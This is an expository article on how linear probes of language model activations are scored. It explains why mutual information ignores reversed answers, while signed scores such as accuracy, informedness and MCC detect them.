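# Do Information-Theoretic Scores Measure What a Linear Probe Has Found?

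## Linear probes and the scores given to them

A neural network processes an input in a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces a new one, and these intermediate numbers are called activations. A large language model has thousands of them for every word, and nothing indicates what each one represents. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations to predict a label they already know, such as a word's part of speech or whether a sentence is true. They don't change the network while training the probe. If the probe predicts the label well on inputs outside its training data, researchers usually conclude that the activations contain information about the label.

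Some researchers grade a probe by counting its right answers. Others use information-theoretic quantities, especially mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The two kinds of score can give very different assessments of the same probe because they are computed from different inputs.

### Training a probe to read truth

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 32 layers. Their simplest dataset has 1,594 statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. The model processes a statement as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and produces 4,096 activations per token at each layer. Poulis and colleagues kept only the activations at the final full stop, because at that position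 the model can draw on the whole sentence. Each statement therefore gives, at each layer, a vector h of 4,096 numbers, with a label y that is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

The probe is a second vector, w, also 4,096 numbers long. After subtracting the training set's average activations from h, one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives the score w · h. A logistic function then squeezes the score into a probability that the statement is true:

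p = σ(w · h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · h))

A score of 0 gives p = 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. The probe is linear because its score is a weighted sum of the activations; σ is applied afterwards and does not change which of two statements ranks higher. Papers on this topic call w a truth direction because it defines a direction in the space of activations.

Logistic regression trains the probe by choosing w to lower the average loss over the training statements. The loss is −log p for a true statement and −log(1 − p) for a false one, so a confident mistake gives a much larger loss than a hesitant one. Plain gradient descent lowers the average by repeatedly adding a small multiple of each statement's (y − p)h to w. If a true statement gets p = 0.12, the error y − p is 0.88 and w moves substantially towards that statement's activations; if p is already 0.99, w hardly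 changes. Poulis and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of a refined version on 1,116 of the statements, with a penalty on large weights, and kept the other 478 for testing.

Probes need to be tested on held-back statements because a linear probe with 4,096 adjustable weights and 1,116 training statements can fit almost any assignment of labels to the training set, even a random one. Testing on held-back statements exposes most of this overfitting, but a probe can still benefit from memorising words that appear in both sets, so some researchers add control tasks with arbitrary labels. On the held-back city statements, the probes are nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards.

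Logistic regression is one way to choose w. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, also tried subtracting the average activations of false statements from the average activations of true ones, which requires no optimisation. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses this method on medical statements and puts the boundary between "true" and "false" halfway between the two averages. This method also produces a linear probe, so the same scores apply.

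### What a good score might show

The name "probe" for such a classifier goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016). Their paper, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, studied how suitable each layer's output in an image classifier was for telling the classes apart. They compared their probes to thermometers placed throughout the network, which take readings without disturbing it. They were wary of probes with several layers. Training a linear probe is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a second-best solution, but training a multi-layer probe has no such guarantee. The practice is slightly older than the name. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces it to two 2015 studies, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words.

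Belinkov also complains that researchers describe successful probes in terms such as "quality", "readability" and "usability", often without defining them. A good score might support at least three claims: that some classifier could read the label from the activations, that this particular probe reads it correctly, or that the network itself uses it.

A probe can fail to read a label that another probe can read from the same activations. Poulis and colleagues trained one probe on statements about how many of two named cities lie in a country, then tested it on statements about five cities. It scored 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on the five-city statements themselves scored 0.82 at the same layer. So the activations distinguished true five-city statements from false ones fairly well, but the probe trained on the easier two-city task missed most of that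 distinction.

A linear probe can also score poorly because it was trained to predict the wrong label. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a network that had learned to play the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to predict whether a piece was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers instead labelled each piece as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, accuracy on the same network rose to 99%.

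A probe's success does not show that the network uses the information the probe reads, because the probe is trained separately and plays no part in the network's behaviour. Belinkov regards this as a main limitation of the method. Marks and Tegmark found that their logistic and difference-of-averages probes classified statements about equally well, yet pushing the activations along the two probes' directions often changed the model's output to very different degrees.

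### Counting right answers

Take a probe that answers "true" whenever p exceeds 0.5, and suppose that a researcher tests it on 100 statements, 50 true and 50 false. The confusion matrix counts the four possible outcomes:

| | Probe answers "true" | Probe answers "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Statement is true | 40 | 10 |
| Statement is false | 10 | 40 |

Accuracy is the share of answers on the diagonal from top left to bottom right:

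accuracy = (true statements called true + false statements called false) / all statements

Here it is (40 + 40) / 100, or 80%.

Accuracy depends on where one sets the threshold. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) avoids that choice. Lower the threshold gradually from 1 to 0 and, at each value, plot the share of true statements that the probe calls true against the share of false statements that it calls true. The area under the resulting curve equals the probability that a randomly drawn true statement gets a higher score than a randomly drawn false one, with ties counting half:

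AUROC = P(score of a true statement > score of a false one) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

If a probe scores two true statements 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones 0.6 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

Accuracy and AUROC are signed scores, which means they change when the answers or the ranking are reversed. Reversing all the answers lowers the accuracy above from 80% to 20%, and reversing the ranking lowers the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.25. Flach (2007) notes in *UAI'07 tutorial on ROC analysis* that inverting the predictions of a worse-than-random classifier makes it better than random, so a very low signed score is also informative.

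Signed scores are common in current work on truth. Poulis and colleagues use AUROC, *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports accuracy, and *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) gives both. The information-theoretic scores come mostly from research on grammar, where labels are often imbalanced. If 90 of 100 statements are true, a probe that answers "true" to everything reaches 90% accuracy without using the activations. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) warns that accuracy can mislead on such data, and reports both accuracy and mutual information.

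### Counting bits

Entropy measures the uncertainty about a label before anyone looks at the activations:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

H(Y) is 1 bit when half the statements are true, the same as for a fair coin, and drops to 0.47 bits when 90% are true, because always guessing "true" would then be right 90% of the time.

Cross-entropy measures how badly the probe's stated probabilities fit the labels. Write q(y|h) for the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of a test statement. Then, over N test statements,

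cross-entropy = −(1/N) Σ log₂ q(y|h)

The cross-entropy score is the training loss computed on test data with base-2 logarithms. A probe that assigns a probability of 0.8 to the correct label on every example has a cross-entropy of 0.32 bits, while one that always assigns it 0.01 has a cross-entropy of 6.64 bits.

Mutual information is the drop in entropy that comes from learning a second variable Z:

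I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

where H(Y|Z) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once Z is known. In the confusion matrix above, a statement that the probe calls true is in fact true 80% of the time, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The answer "false" leaves the same amount. The mutual information between labels and answers is therefore 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. It is never negative, and it cannot exceed the entropy of the label.

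### Three quantities under one name

The 0.28 bits are the probe's output information, I(Y;Ŷ), where Ŷ stands for the probe's answers. The confusion matrix contains everything needed to estimate it.

Representation information, I(Y;H), replaces the probe's answers with the activations H. Its definition involves no probe, so it covers everything about the label that any method could extract from the 4,096 numbers. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) describes it as what an ideal probe would report, but also as intractable, because nobody knows the full distribution of the activations and a few thousand examples are far too few to estimate it in a space that large.

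Papers usually compute the log-loss gain, which is the entropy of the labels minus the probe's cross-entropy on test data. Averaged over the whole distribution, no probe's cross-entropy can fall below H(Y|H), so the log-loss gain is a lower bound on representation information, and *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) uses it as one. The problem is how some papers label this bound. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* reports it under the heading of mutual information, as does *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (2020), though the latter keeps "lower-bound" in the name. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, call it the "MI estimate".

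Output information and log-loss gain can differ sharply for the same set of answers. Suppose the probe with 80% accuracy always assigns a probability of 0.8 to the answer it gives. Its cross-entropy is 0.72 bits and its log-loss gain is 0.28, equal to its output information. If it assigns 0.99 instead and gives the same answers, the confusion matrix doesn't change, so neither do accuracy and output information. But each of the 20 mistakes now has a loss of 6.64 bits, which raises the cross-entropy to 1.34 bits and lowers the log-loss gain to −0.34. The gain is negative because the probe assigns too much probability to its answers, and it cannot be a mutual information, which is never negative.

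Output information and representation information, by contrast, stand in a fixed order. The probe computes its answer from the activations and from nothing else, so for someone who already knows H, the answer Ŷ adds nothing about the label: I(Y;Ŷ|H) = 0. One can split up what the activations and the answer jointly reveal about the label in two ways:

I(Y;H,Ŷ) = I(Y;H) + I(Y;Ŷ|H)

I(Y;H,Ŷ) = I(Y;Ŷ) + I(Y;H|Ŷ)

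The last term of the upper line is zero, and the last term of the lower line cannot be negative. Hence

I(Y;Ŷ) ≤ I(Y;H)

By the data-processing inequality, processing can lose information about the label but cannot create any. If the probe's output information is 0.28 bits, the activations carry at least 0.28 bits about truth, ignoring sampling error in a test of 100 statements, and may carry up to the full bit. A low value is therefore weak evidence of how much information the activations carry, since the probe may have lost most of it.

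The same inequality applies from layer to layer, which was Alain and Bengio's starting point. A photograph of the savannah holds at most one bit about whether it shows a lion, and no later layer can add to that. Yet their probes improved with depth. In ResNet-50, which sorts images into 1,000 classes, the probe's error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. They argued that the network rearranges information into a form that a linear classifier can use, even as the total shrinks or stays level. But the rule that information cannot grow with depth applies only to a layer's activations as a whole. The activations at a single token, such as the full stop in the truth example, can gain information because later layers bring it in from other tokens.

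A fully inverted probe calls every true statement false and every false statement true. Its accuracy is 0% and its AUROC is 0, but on a set with equal numbers of true and false statements its output information is 1 bit, the same as that of a probe that makes no errors. Anyone who scores probes by mutual information therefore has to explain what a score of 1 bit is evidence of.

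## Why reversing a probe's answers leaves mutual information unchanged

Mutual information ignores a reversal because its formula contains only probabilities. Written out in full, a probe's output information is

I(Y;Ŷ) = Σ p(y,ŷ) log₂ [ p(y,ŷ) / (p(y) p(ŷ)) ]

with one term for each pairing of a label y with an answer ŷ. A truth probe has four pairings, one for each cell of the confusion matrix. Nothing in the formula depends on whether y and ŷ agree, so the term for true statements called true has the same form as the term for true statements called false.

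Now replace every answer ŷ with g(ŷ), where g is one-to-one, meaning that it never turns two different answers into the same one. The new answer g(ŷ) appears on exactly the statements where the old answer ŷ appeared. Hence p(g(ŷ)) = p(ŷ) and p(y,g(ŷ)) = p(y,ŷ). The sum has the same terms as before in a different order, so

I(Y;g(Ŷ)) = I(Y;Ŷ)

For a truth probe, g turns "true" into "false" and "false" into "true", which swaps the two columns of the confusion matrix.

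The data-processing inequality gives the same result. The new answers g(Ŷ) cannot carry more information about the label than Ŷ, because one can compute them from Ŷ, and they cannot carry less if one can also compute Ŷ from them. That is impossible when g merges answers. For example, someone who replaces the tags "verb" and "adjective" with "other" can't recover the original tags, and may lose information about the label.

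### The balanced case in numbers

Suppose a probe correctly classifies 90% of the true statements and 90% of the false ones in a test set with equal numbers of each. Each answer it gives has a 0.1 chance of being wrong. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits, so the output information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Reversing the answers lowers accuracy to 0.1. A statement that the reversed probe calls true is false 90% of the time, so the remaining uncertainty is still 0.469 bits and the output information is still 0.531 bits.

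The log-loss gain separates the two probes. Suppose that both assign a probability of 0.9 to whatever answer they give. A right answer then has a loss of 0.152 bits and a wrong one a loss of 3.32 bits:

| | Accuracy 0.9 | Accuracy 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 | 0.1 × 0.152 + 0.9 × 3.32 = 3.00 |
| Log-loss gain | +0.53 | −2.00 |
| Output information | 0.53 | 0.53 |

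Some probing papers call the log-loss gain "mutual information", so two researchers could report 0.53 and −2.00 under that name for the same inverted probe without either making an arithmetic error.

Statisticians knew about the tie before anyone applied these scores to language models. In *Information-Theoretic Measures for Objective Evaluation of Classifications*, Hu, He and Yuan (2011) studied scores that rescale mutual information to run from 0 to 1. They proved that a classifier can score 1 either by getting every answer right or by swapping the classes so consistently that exchanging labels in the confusion matrix removes all the errors. They therefore call a score of 1 a "necessary, but not sufficient" condition of exact classification.

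Some of the other information-theoretic scores in their paper have a worse problem. Scores based on divergence compare only the overall frequencies of the labels and the answers. On a balanced test set, a probe that guesses at random gets a perfect score if it happens to answer "true" exactly half the time, and exchanging labels does not correct its mistakes. The paper's "cross-entropy" scores have the same problem because they too use only overall frequencies. A probe's cross-entropy, as defined earlier, avoids it by comparing probabilities with labels one statement at a time.

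### Where the sign disappears

Code "true" as +1 and "false" as −1, for both labels and answers, and let ρ be the correlation between them. In the balanced case with equal error rates, accuracy is (1 + ρ)/2. Accuracy 0.9 corresponds to ρ = 0.8 and accuracy 0.1 to ρ = −0.8. Expanding the output information as a power series in ρ gives

I(Y;Ŷ) = (1 / ln 2) × (ρ²/2 + ρ⁴/12 + ρ⁶/30 + …)

Every power is even, so ρ and −ρ give the same result. If the association is weak, the first term accounts for nearly all of the total:

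I(Y;Ŷ) ≈ ρ² / (2 ln 2)

A probe with accuracy 0.6 has ρ = 0.2, and one with accuracy 0.4 has ρ = −0.2. Both have ρ² = 0.04 and output information of about 0.029 bits. The approximation also works for weak association on imbalanced data. It is too low when the association is strong. At accuracy 0.9, it gives 0.46 bits instead of 0.53.

Because of the square, output information can fall as a probe answers more examples correctly. As accuracy rises from 0.1 to 0.5, output information drops from 0.531 bits to zero, then returns to 0.531 bits as accuracy reaches 0.9. Hu and colleagues regard this as an intrinsic shortcoming of the scores based on mutual information. Steingold and Laclavík (2015), in *Information Theoretic Metrics for Multi-Class Predictor Evaluation*, plotted the effect for 200 examples, 20 of them positive. They made a perfect classifier gradually worse until it got every example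 wrong. Accuracy fell steadily from 1 to 0, while the share of the label's entropy that the answers captured fell from 1 to 0 at the halfway point and then returned to 1.

The square also makes estimates from small tests too high. A probe that guesses at random will usually show a small positive or negative correlation with the labels. Over many tests of N statements these correlations average out to zero, but their squares average about 1/N. The probe's estimated output information is therefore about 1/(2N ln 2) bits on average, which is 0.007 bits for 100 statements. That is small next to the 0.531 bits of a probe with accuracy 0.9, but a quarter of the 0.029 bits of a probe with accuracy 0.6. With k labels and k possible answers the bias is roughly (k − 1)² times as large, or about 0.06 bits for ten classes and 1,000 test examples. Accuracy has no such bias, because its chance errors average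 out to zero over many tests.

### More than two classes

With two classes, the only one-to-one relabellings are leaving the answers alone and reversing them. With k classes there are k! = k × (k − 1) × … × 1, and all of them have the same output information. For example, a part-of-speech probe might call every noun a verb, every verb an adjective and every adjective a noun. It is never right, but if the three classes are equally common, its answers still carry the full log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, as do those of the five other relabellings, including the correct one.

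The outputs of a ten-class probe can be relabelled in 3,628,800 ways, including the one that changes nothing. If the original probe is perfect, only one of these versions labels every class correctly, and 1,334,961 label every class incorrectly. All of them have the same mutual information with the true classes.

One can also infer less about a probe from zero accuracy when there are more classes. With two classes, the correct label is always the one the probe did not choose. With ten equally common classes, a probe that picks one of the nine wrong labels at random also has zero accuracy, but each answer rules out only one label. Its output information is log₂ 10 − log₂ 9 = 0.15 bits, out of a possible 3.32. The term "inverted probe" is therefore clear for two classes, but with ten one has to specify which labels the probe has exchanged.

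### Renaming the labels before training

Suppose that a researcher codes false statements as 1 and true ones as 0, the opposite of the usual convention, and only then trains the probe. Training will simply produce the opposite weights. Start both the usual training run and the renamed one with all weights at zero. Whenever the weights are w in the first run and −w in the second, the predicted probabilities are p and 1 − p, because σ(−w · h) = 1 − σ(w · h). The errors that drive the next update are then

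usual labels: y − p

renamed labels: (1 − y) − (1 − p) = −(y − p)

Every update in the second run is thus the negative of the corresponding update in the first, and the run ends at −w. A penalty on large weights makes no difference, since w and −w are equally large. If the researcher tests the second probe with the renamed labels, its accuracy, AUROC, log-loss gain and output information all match those of the first. The second probe has learned a different code for the same distinction, so it isn't inverted.

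Reversing the answers after training differs from renaming the classes before training, because the labels keep their meaning while the answers change theirs. Accuracy drops from 0.9 to 0.1, and the log-loss gain drops from +0.53 to −2.00. A clerical error can cause this if the training file codes true statements as 1 and the test file codes them as 0. It can also happen without an error, if the relation between activations and labels is reversed in the test data. The choice of class names before training is arbitrary, but a mismatch between training and testing still matters, and output information does not reveal it.

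### Recalibration and its price

A researcher with some labelled statements can repair an inverted probe without retraining it. The researcher counts how often each label occurs for each of the probe's answers and uses those frequencies as the new probabilities. For the probe with accuracy 0.1, only 10% of the statements it calls true are true, so the answer "true" now stands for a probability of 0.1. The cross-entropy falls from 3.00 bits to 0.47, and the log-loss gain rises from −2.00 to +0.53.

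The match with output information is exact in general. No way of turning answers into probabilities can achieve an average loss below H(Y|Ŷ), and using the true frequencies achieves it. Output information is therefore the log-loss gain that a probe's answers would have after ideal recalibration:

I(Y;Ŷ) = the highest log-loss gain over all maps from Ŷ to probabilities

The researcher should fit the map on statements outside the test set, because fitting it on the test set reproduces the estimated output information, including its upward bias.

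Probes give graded scores, so researchers often recalibrate them with a formula such as p = σ(a·s + b), where s is the old score. Setting a = −1 and b = 0 completely repairs the inverted probe here. Temperature scaling cannot do this because it multiplies every score by the same positive number. At best, it shrinks all scores towards zero, which moves the probabilities towards 0.5 and raises the gain towards zero. Recalibration can therefore correct the inversion only if the method allows a negative a.

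Mutual information computed from the graded scores does not depend on their order or their sign. If a probe gives every true statement a score of 0.5 and splits the false ones evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, the score determines the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But the AUROC is 0.5, the value for random guessing, and no choice of a and b can separate the classes, so recovering the information requires a more flexible map.

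Wang and Hu (2007) proposed a simpler fix for classifiers with two classes. They derived normalised mutual information as a nonlinear function of accuracy, precision and recall, and found that it equals 1 both for a classifier with no errors and for one with no right answers. They recommended ranking classifiers by information, then reversing the top classifier's answers if its accuracy is below 0.5. In their example, with 50 positive and 50 negative cases, the classifier ranked highest by information out of six has an accuracy of 0.2, and ranking by accuracy alone would have put it near the bottom. Reversing its answers raises its accuracy to 0.8 and leaves its normalised information at 0.296.

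Specifying which relabelling of k classes to apply takes log₂ k! bits if every relabelling is equally likely beforehand. That is 1 bit for two classes and 21.8 bits for ten. The relabelling is specified only once for the whole dataset, so it takes few bits compared with the information in the answers. At 0.531 bits per statement, 478 test statements give 254 bits in total.

Determining the direction can take many labelled examples, even though the direction is only 1 bit of information. If a researcher knows that accuracy is either 0.9 or 0.1, going with the majority of five labelled statements identifies the direction correctly 99% of the time. If accuracy is either 0.6 or 0.4, the researcher needs about 65 statements for 95% confidence.

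### When the invariance is right

A score for how much information a probe's answers carry should not change when those answers are reversed. An inverted probe's 0.531 bits are as good a lower bound on the information in the activations as an accurate probe's, so a score that penalised the inversion would understate the evidence about the activations. Usable information similarly does not depend on the probe's sign, because any family of linear probes that contains the weights w normally also contains −w.

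Steingold and Laclavík list tasks where swapping names does no harm, such as group detection, which sorts items into groups whose names carry no meaning. In character recognition, by contrast, a program that reads every A as B and every B as A has failed. Both tasks could produce the same confusion matrix, so the matrix alone is not enough to determine whether the swap matters.

The objection is that undoing a reversal requires labels, and someone who uses a probe on new statements usually has none. In a balanced set, both the accurate probe and the inverted one answer "true" half the time, so their answers alone don't reveal which probe is which. If the user considers the two equally likely, the answer for a single statement provides no information about that statement, because a statement labeled "true" is equally likely to be true or false. The answers for 478 statements together provide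 all but 1 of the 254 bits, because they sort the statements into a mostly true group and a mostly false group, and the user lacks only the bit that identifies which group is which.

This is how the defence and the objection can both be right. One missing bit out of 254 hardly affects the claim that the answers, and therefore the activations, contain information about truth. But the claim that this probe reads truth correctly depends on that bit, because it determines whether the answers are reversed. A company that used an inverted probe to flag false statements would flag mostly true ones, however high the output information. Evidence that the probe reads truth correctly has to come from a score that changes when the answers are reversed.

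### Scores that keep the sign

Several scores besides accuracy and AUROC meet that requirement. Write TP for the number of true statements that the probe calls true, FN for true statements called false, TN for false statements called false and FP for false statements called true. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

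Informedness puts the same quantity on a scale from −1 to 1:

informedness = TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP) − 1

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between labels and answers, calculated from the confusion matrix:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Reversing the answers exchanges TP with FN and TN with FP. In the formula for MCC, the numerator changes sign and the factors under the square root only change places, so MCC becomes −MCC. The others follow from their definitions:

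| Score | Value before reversal | Value after reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | a | 1 − a |
| Balanced accuracy | b | 1 − b |
| AUROC | r | 1 − r |
| Informedness | j | −j |
| MCC | m | −m |
| Output information | i | i |

AUROC requires the probe's graded scores. With only yes-or-no answers, it equals balanced accuracy. With graded scores, it can show that a probe ranks statements well even when its threshold is bad. For example, a probe that scores every true statement 0.9 and every false one 0.7 has an AUROC of 1, but with the threshold at 0.5 it calls every statement true and has no output information.

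Informedness and MCC always have the same sign. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, derived the relation between them:

MCC = informedness × √[φ(1 − φ) / (β(1 − β))]

where φ is the share of statements that are true and β the share that the probe calls true. They generally prefer MCC, because it is high only if the probe does well on both classes and both of its answers are reliable. They make an exception for test sets whose mix of classes doesn't reflect the population of interest, where they recommend informedness. Many probing datasets fall under that exception, since the researchers decide how many true and false statements to include.

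*We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) also favours informedness. It simulates a model that answers half the questions correctly without guessing and guesses the rest in proportion to how common each answer is. On yes-or-no questions, the model's accuracy is about 0.75, while its informedness is 0.5, the share it answers without guessing. With balanced answers and equal error rates, its output information would be 0.19 bits. It is hard to tell from either the accuracy or the output information that the model guesses on half the questions.

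Another reasonable requirement is that adding a right answer should never lower a score. Opitz shows in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that accuracy and balanced accuracy meet this requirement for any number of classes, but MCC does not. MCC fails only with three or more classes, while output information can fail even with two.

### The case against accuracy

Comparing several classifiers shows the weakness of accuracy on imbalanced data most clearly. Murphy (2007), in *Performance evaluation of binary classifiers*, gives an example that he credits to a 2006 technical report by Wallach. Restated for true and false statements, the example has 100 statements, of which 90 are true. Classifier A calls everything true. Classifier B gets all 10 false statements right but calls 10 true statements false. Classifier C also gets all 10 false statements right but calls 12 true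 statements false.

A and B both have accuracy 0.90, although A's answers are useless. When B answers "true", it is always right, and when it answers "false", the chance that the statement is false rises from 10% to 50%. Output information is 0 for A and 0.187 nats for B (one nat is about 1.44 bits). By accuracy, C (0.88) even ranks below A.

Murphy argues that the sensible order is B, then C, then A, and that only mutual information produces it among the scores he compares. Those are accuracy, precision, recall and the F-score, a combination of precision and recall. He did not include the signed scores that correct for class imbalance. The table adds them, along with a reversed version of B:

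| Score | A | B | C | B reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Informedness | 0 | 0.89 | 0.87 | −0.89 |
| MCC | 0 | 0.67 | 0.63 | −0.67 |
| Output information (nats) | 0 | 0.187 | 0.174 | 0.187 |

MCC is 0/0 for A, which by convention counts as 0. Balanced accuracy, informedness and MCC all rank B first, then C, then A, and the reversed B last. The sdt-metrics documentation page for *mutual_info* reports that d′, a signed measure from signal detection research, gives Murphy's preferred order as well. The example is therefore a good argument against using plain accuracy on imbalanced data, but not against using signed measures.

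Accuracy can also hide differences when there are more than two classes. Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno, in *Two Information-Theoretic Tools to Assess the Performance of Multi-class Classifiers*, discuss three confusion matrices, each with 50 right answers out of 60. In two of them the three classes are equally common, and the mutual information between answers and labels is 0.96 bits in one and 0.78 in the other. In the third, 50 of the 60 examples belong to a single class, the classifier chooses that class 56 times, and the mutual information is only 0.06 bits. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the labels in the third matrix have only 0.82 bits of entropy, against 1.58 in the other two, but the classifier still captures less than a tenth of those 0.82 bits.

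Class imbalance also undermines Wang and Hu's rule of reversing a classifier when its accuracy is below 0.5. Suppose that 90 of 100 statements are true, and that a probe labels 80 of the true statements and all 10 false statements as true. Its accuracy is 0.80, so the rule does not reverse it. Yet it labels 100% of the false statements as true and only 89% of the true ones, so its answers are slightly negatively correlated with the truth. Its informedness and MCC are both −0.11. Reversing it makes both positive but lowers its accuracy to 0.20. On imbalanced data, the sign of informedness or MCC is therefore a better basis than accuracy for deciding whether to reverse a probe.

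## What it means to measure the information in the activations

Output information describes one probe's answers. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* proposes that probing should instead estimate representation information, I(Y;H), which is a property of the activations. The probe is then only an instrument, so the direction of its answers does not matter in itself. Under this proposal, though, the activations cannot contain more information about a label than the sentence they came from does, so several later papers changed the definition of information.

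### How a probe gives a lower bound

Write p(y|h) for the true probability of a label given the activations and q(y|h) for the probe's probability. Nobody knows p, but one can still split the probe's loss on a single example into two parts:

−log₂ q(y|h) = −log₂ p(y|h) + log₂ [p(y|h) / q(y|h)]

Averaged over the true distribution, the first part becomes H(Y|H), the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. The second becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the number of extra bits that the probe loses by using q instead of p. Subtracting both from the entropy of the labels gives

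log-loss gain = I(Y;H) − average KL(p‖q)

Because the KL divergence is never negative, the log-loss gain is a lower bound on representation information. The two are equal only when the probe's probabilities match the true ones.

The inverted probe has accuracy 0.1 and stated confidence 0.9. If the activations contain no information about the label beyond what the probe's answers provide, representation information is 0.53 bits. The average KL divergence is 0.8 × log₂ 9, or about 2.5 bits, so the gain is −2.00 bits. The gain is still a correct lower bound on representation information, but it adds nothing here because representation information is already known to be at least zero.

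Since a higher gain gives a tighter bound, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* advises researchers to use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex. If a probe predicts the labels of new examples from the activations alone, the activations must contain information about those labels. The paper therefore rejects the distinction between a probe that finds the answer in the activations and one that learns the task itself. Many researchers prefer simple probes because they worry that a powerful one will learn the task.

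### Eleven languages

The paper tests this approach on multilingual BERT, a language model that reads a whole sentence at once and produces a vector for each word. The researchers predicted parts of speech in Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu, Turkish and Urdu. For each estimate, they trained 50 multi-layer probes with randomly chosen settings, kept the one with the lowest validation cross-entropy, and measured its cross-entropy on test data.

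They compared BERT with two control representations that ignore the rest of the sentence. One was fastText, which assigns each word a fixed vector learned from a large body of text. The other, called one-hot, gave each word a vector that the probe learned from the tagging data alone. Four of the languages show the range of results, in bits:

| Language | Entropy of the tags | Cross-entropy, BERT | Cross-entropy, fastText | Cross-entropy, one-hot |
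|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| Basque | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 |

BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, by at most 0.27 bits (Korean). In English, fastText already removed 3.22 of the 3.61 bits of uncertainty. Context mattered more for predicting dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object. BERT beat fastText in all eleven languages on this task, but its largest advantage, in English, was 0.55 bits, or 12% of the entropy.

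In Turkish, BERT appears to carry 0.13 bits less information about parts of speech than fastText. But if BERT's vector identifies the word, it must carry at least as much, because one could use it to look up the word's fastText vector. The probe on BERT's activations must then have missed more of the available information than the probe on fastText. Each log-loss gain is a lower bound on the information, but the difference between two lower bounds does not bound the difference in information. For the same reason, the positive differences, including the 0.16 bits for English, could be too high or too low.

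### The sentence already contains the information

A network computes its activations H from a sentence S, so I(Y;H) ≤ I(Y;S) by the data-processing inequality. If one can also reconstruct S from H, then I(Y;S) ≤ I(Y;H), and the two quantities are equal.

The paper argues that the original sentence can, in principle, be reconstructed from the activations. There are only countably many sentences, while the space of activation vectors is uncountable, so two different sentences almost certainly never produce exactly the same activations. This assumes unlimited numerical precision, which computers don't have. If the argument is right, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original text.

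The exact condition for equality is weaker. Since the activations depend only on the sentence,

I(Y;S) = I(Y;H) + I(Y;S|H)

The two are equal whenever the last term is zero, which happens when the sentence adds no information about the label once the activations are known. A network can therefore merge several sentences into one vector without losing information about the label if the label has the same probabilities for all of them.

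Equality can fail when a researcher probes only one token, such as the full stop in the truth example, because that token's activations may hold only part of the information in the sentence.

For whole layers, though, representation information is a poor measure of quality. All layers score the same if each one preserves the sentence, and if some lose information, the earliest layer has the highest score or ties for it. A network with random weights would usually score the same as a trained one, since it also tends to give different sentences different activations.

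Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that a table assigning each sentence a unique whole number has the same mutual information with any label as BERT's activations do, although the activations are far more useful.

With perfect probes, the difference between BERT and a representation of the word alone would be I(Y;S|W), the information that the sentence S adds about the label Y once the word W is known. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, and the rest of the sentence usually settles which. This quantity is a property of English, so it would be the same for any network that preserves the sentence. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* accepts this consequence and recommends that future work define how easy the information is to extract.

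### Counting only what a probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already proposed a suitable definition. They start with a predictive family V, the set of predictors that an observer may use. For a label with two values, the linear family contains every probe of the form

p = σ(w · h + b)

where b is an adjustable constant. The conditional V-entropy, H_V(Y|H), is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any member of the family can achieve with the activations. H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without them. Usable information is the difference:

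I_V(H→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|H)

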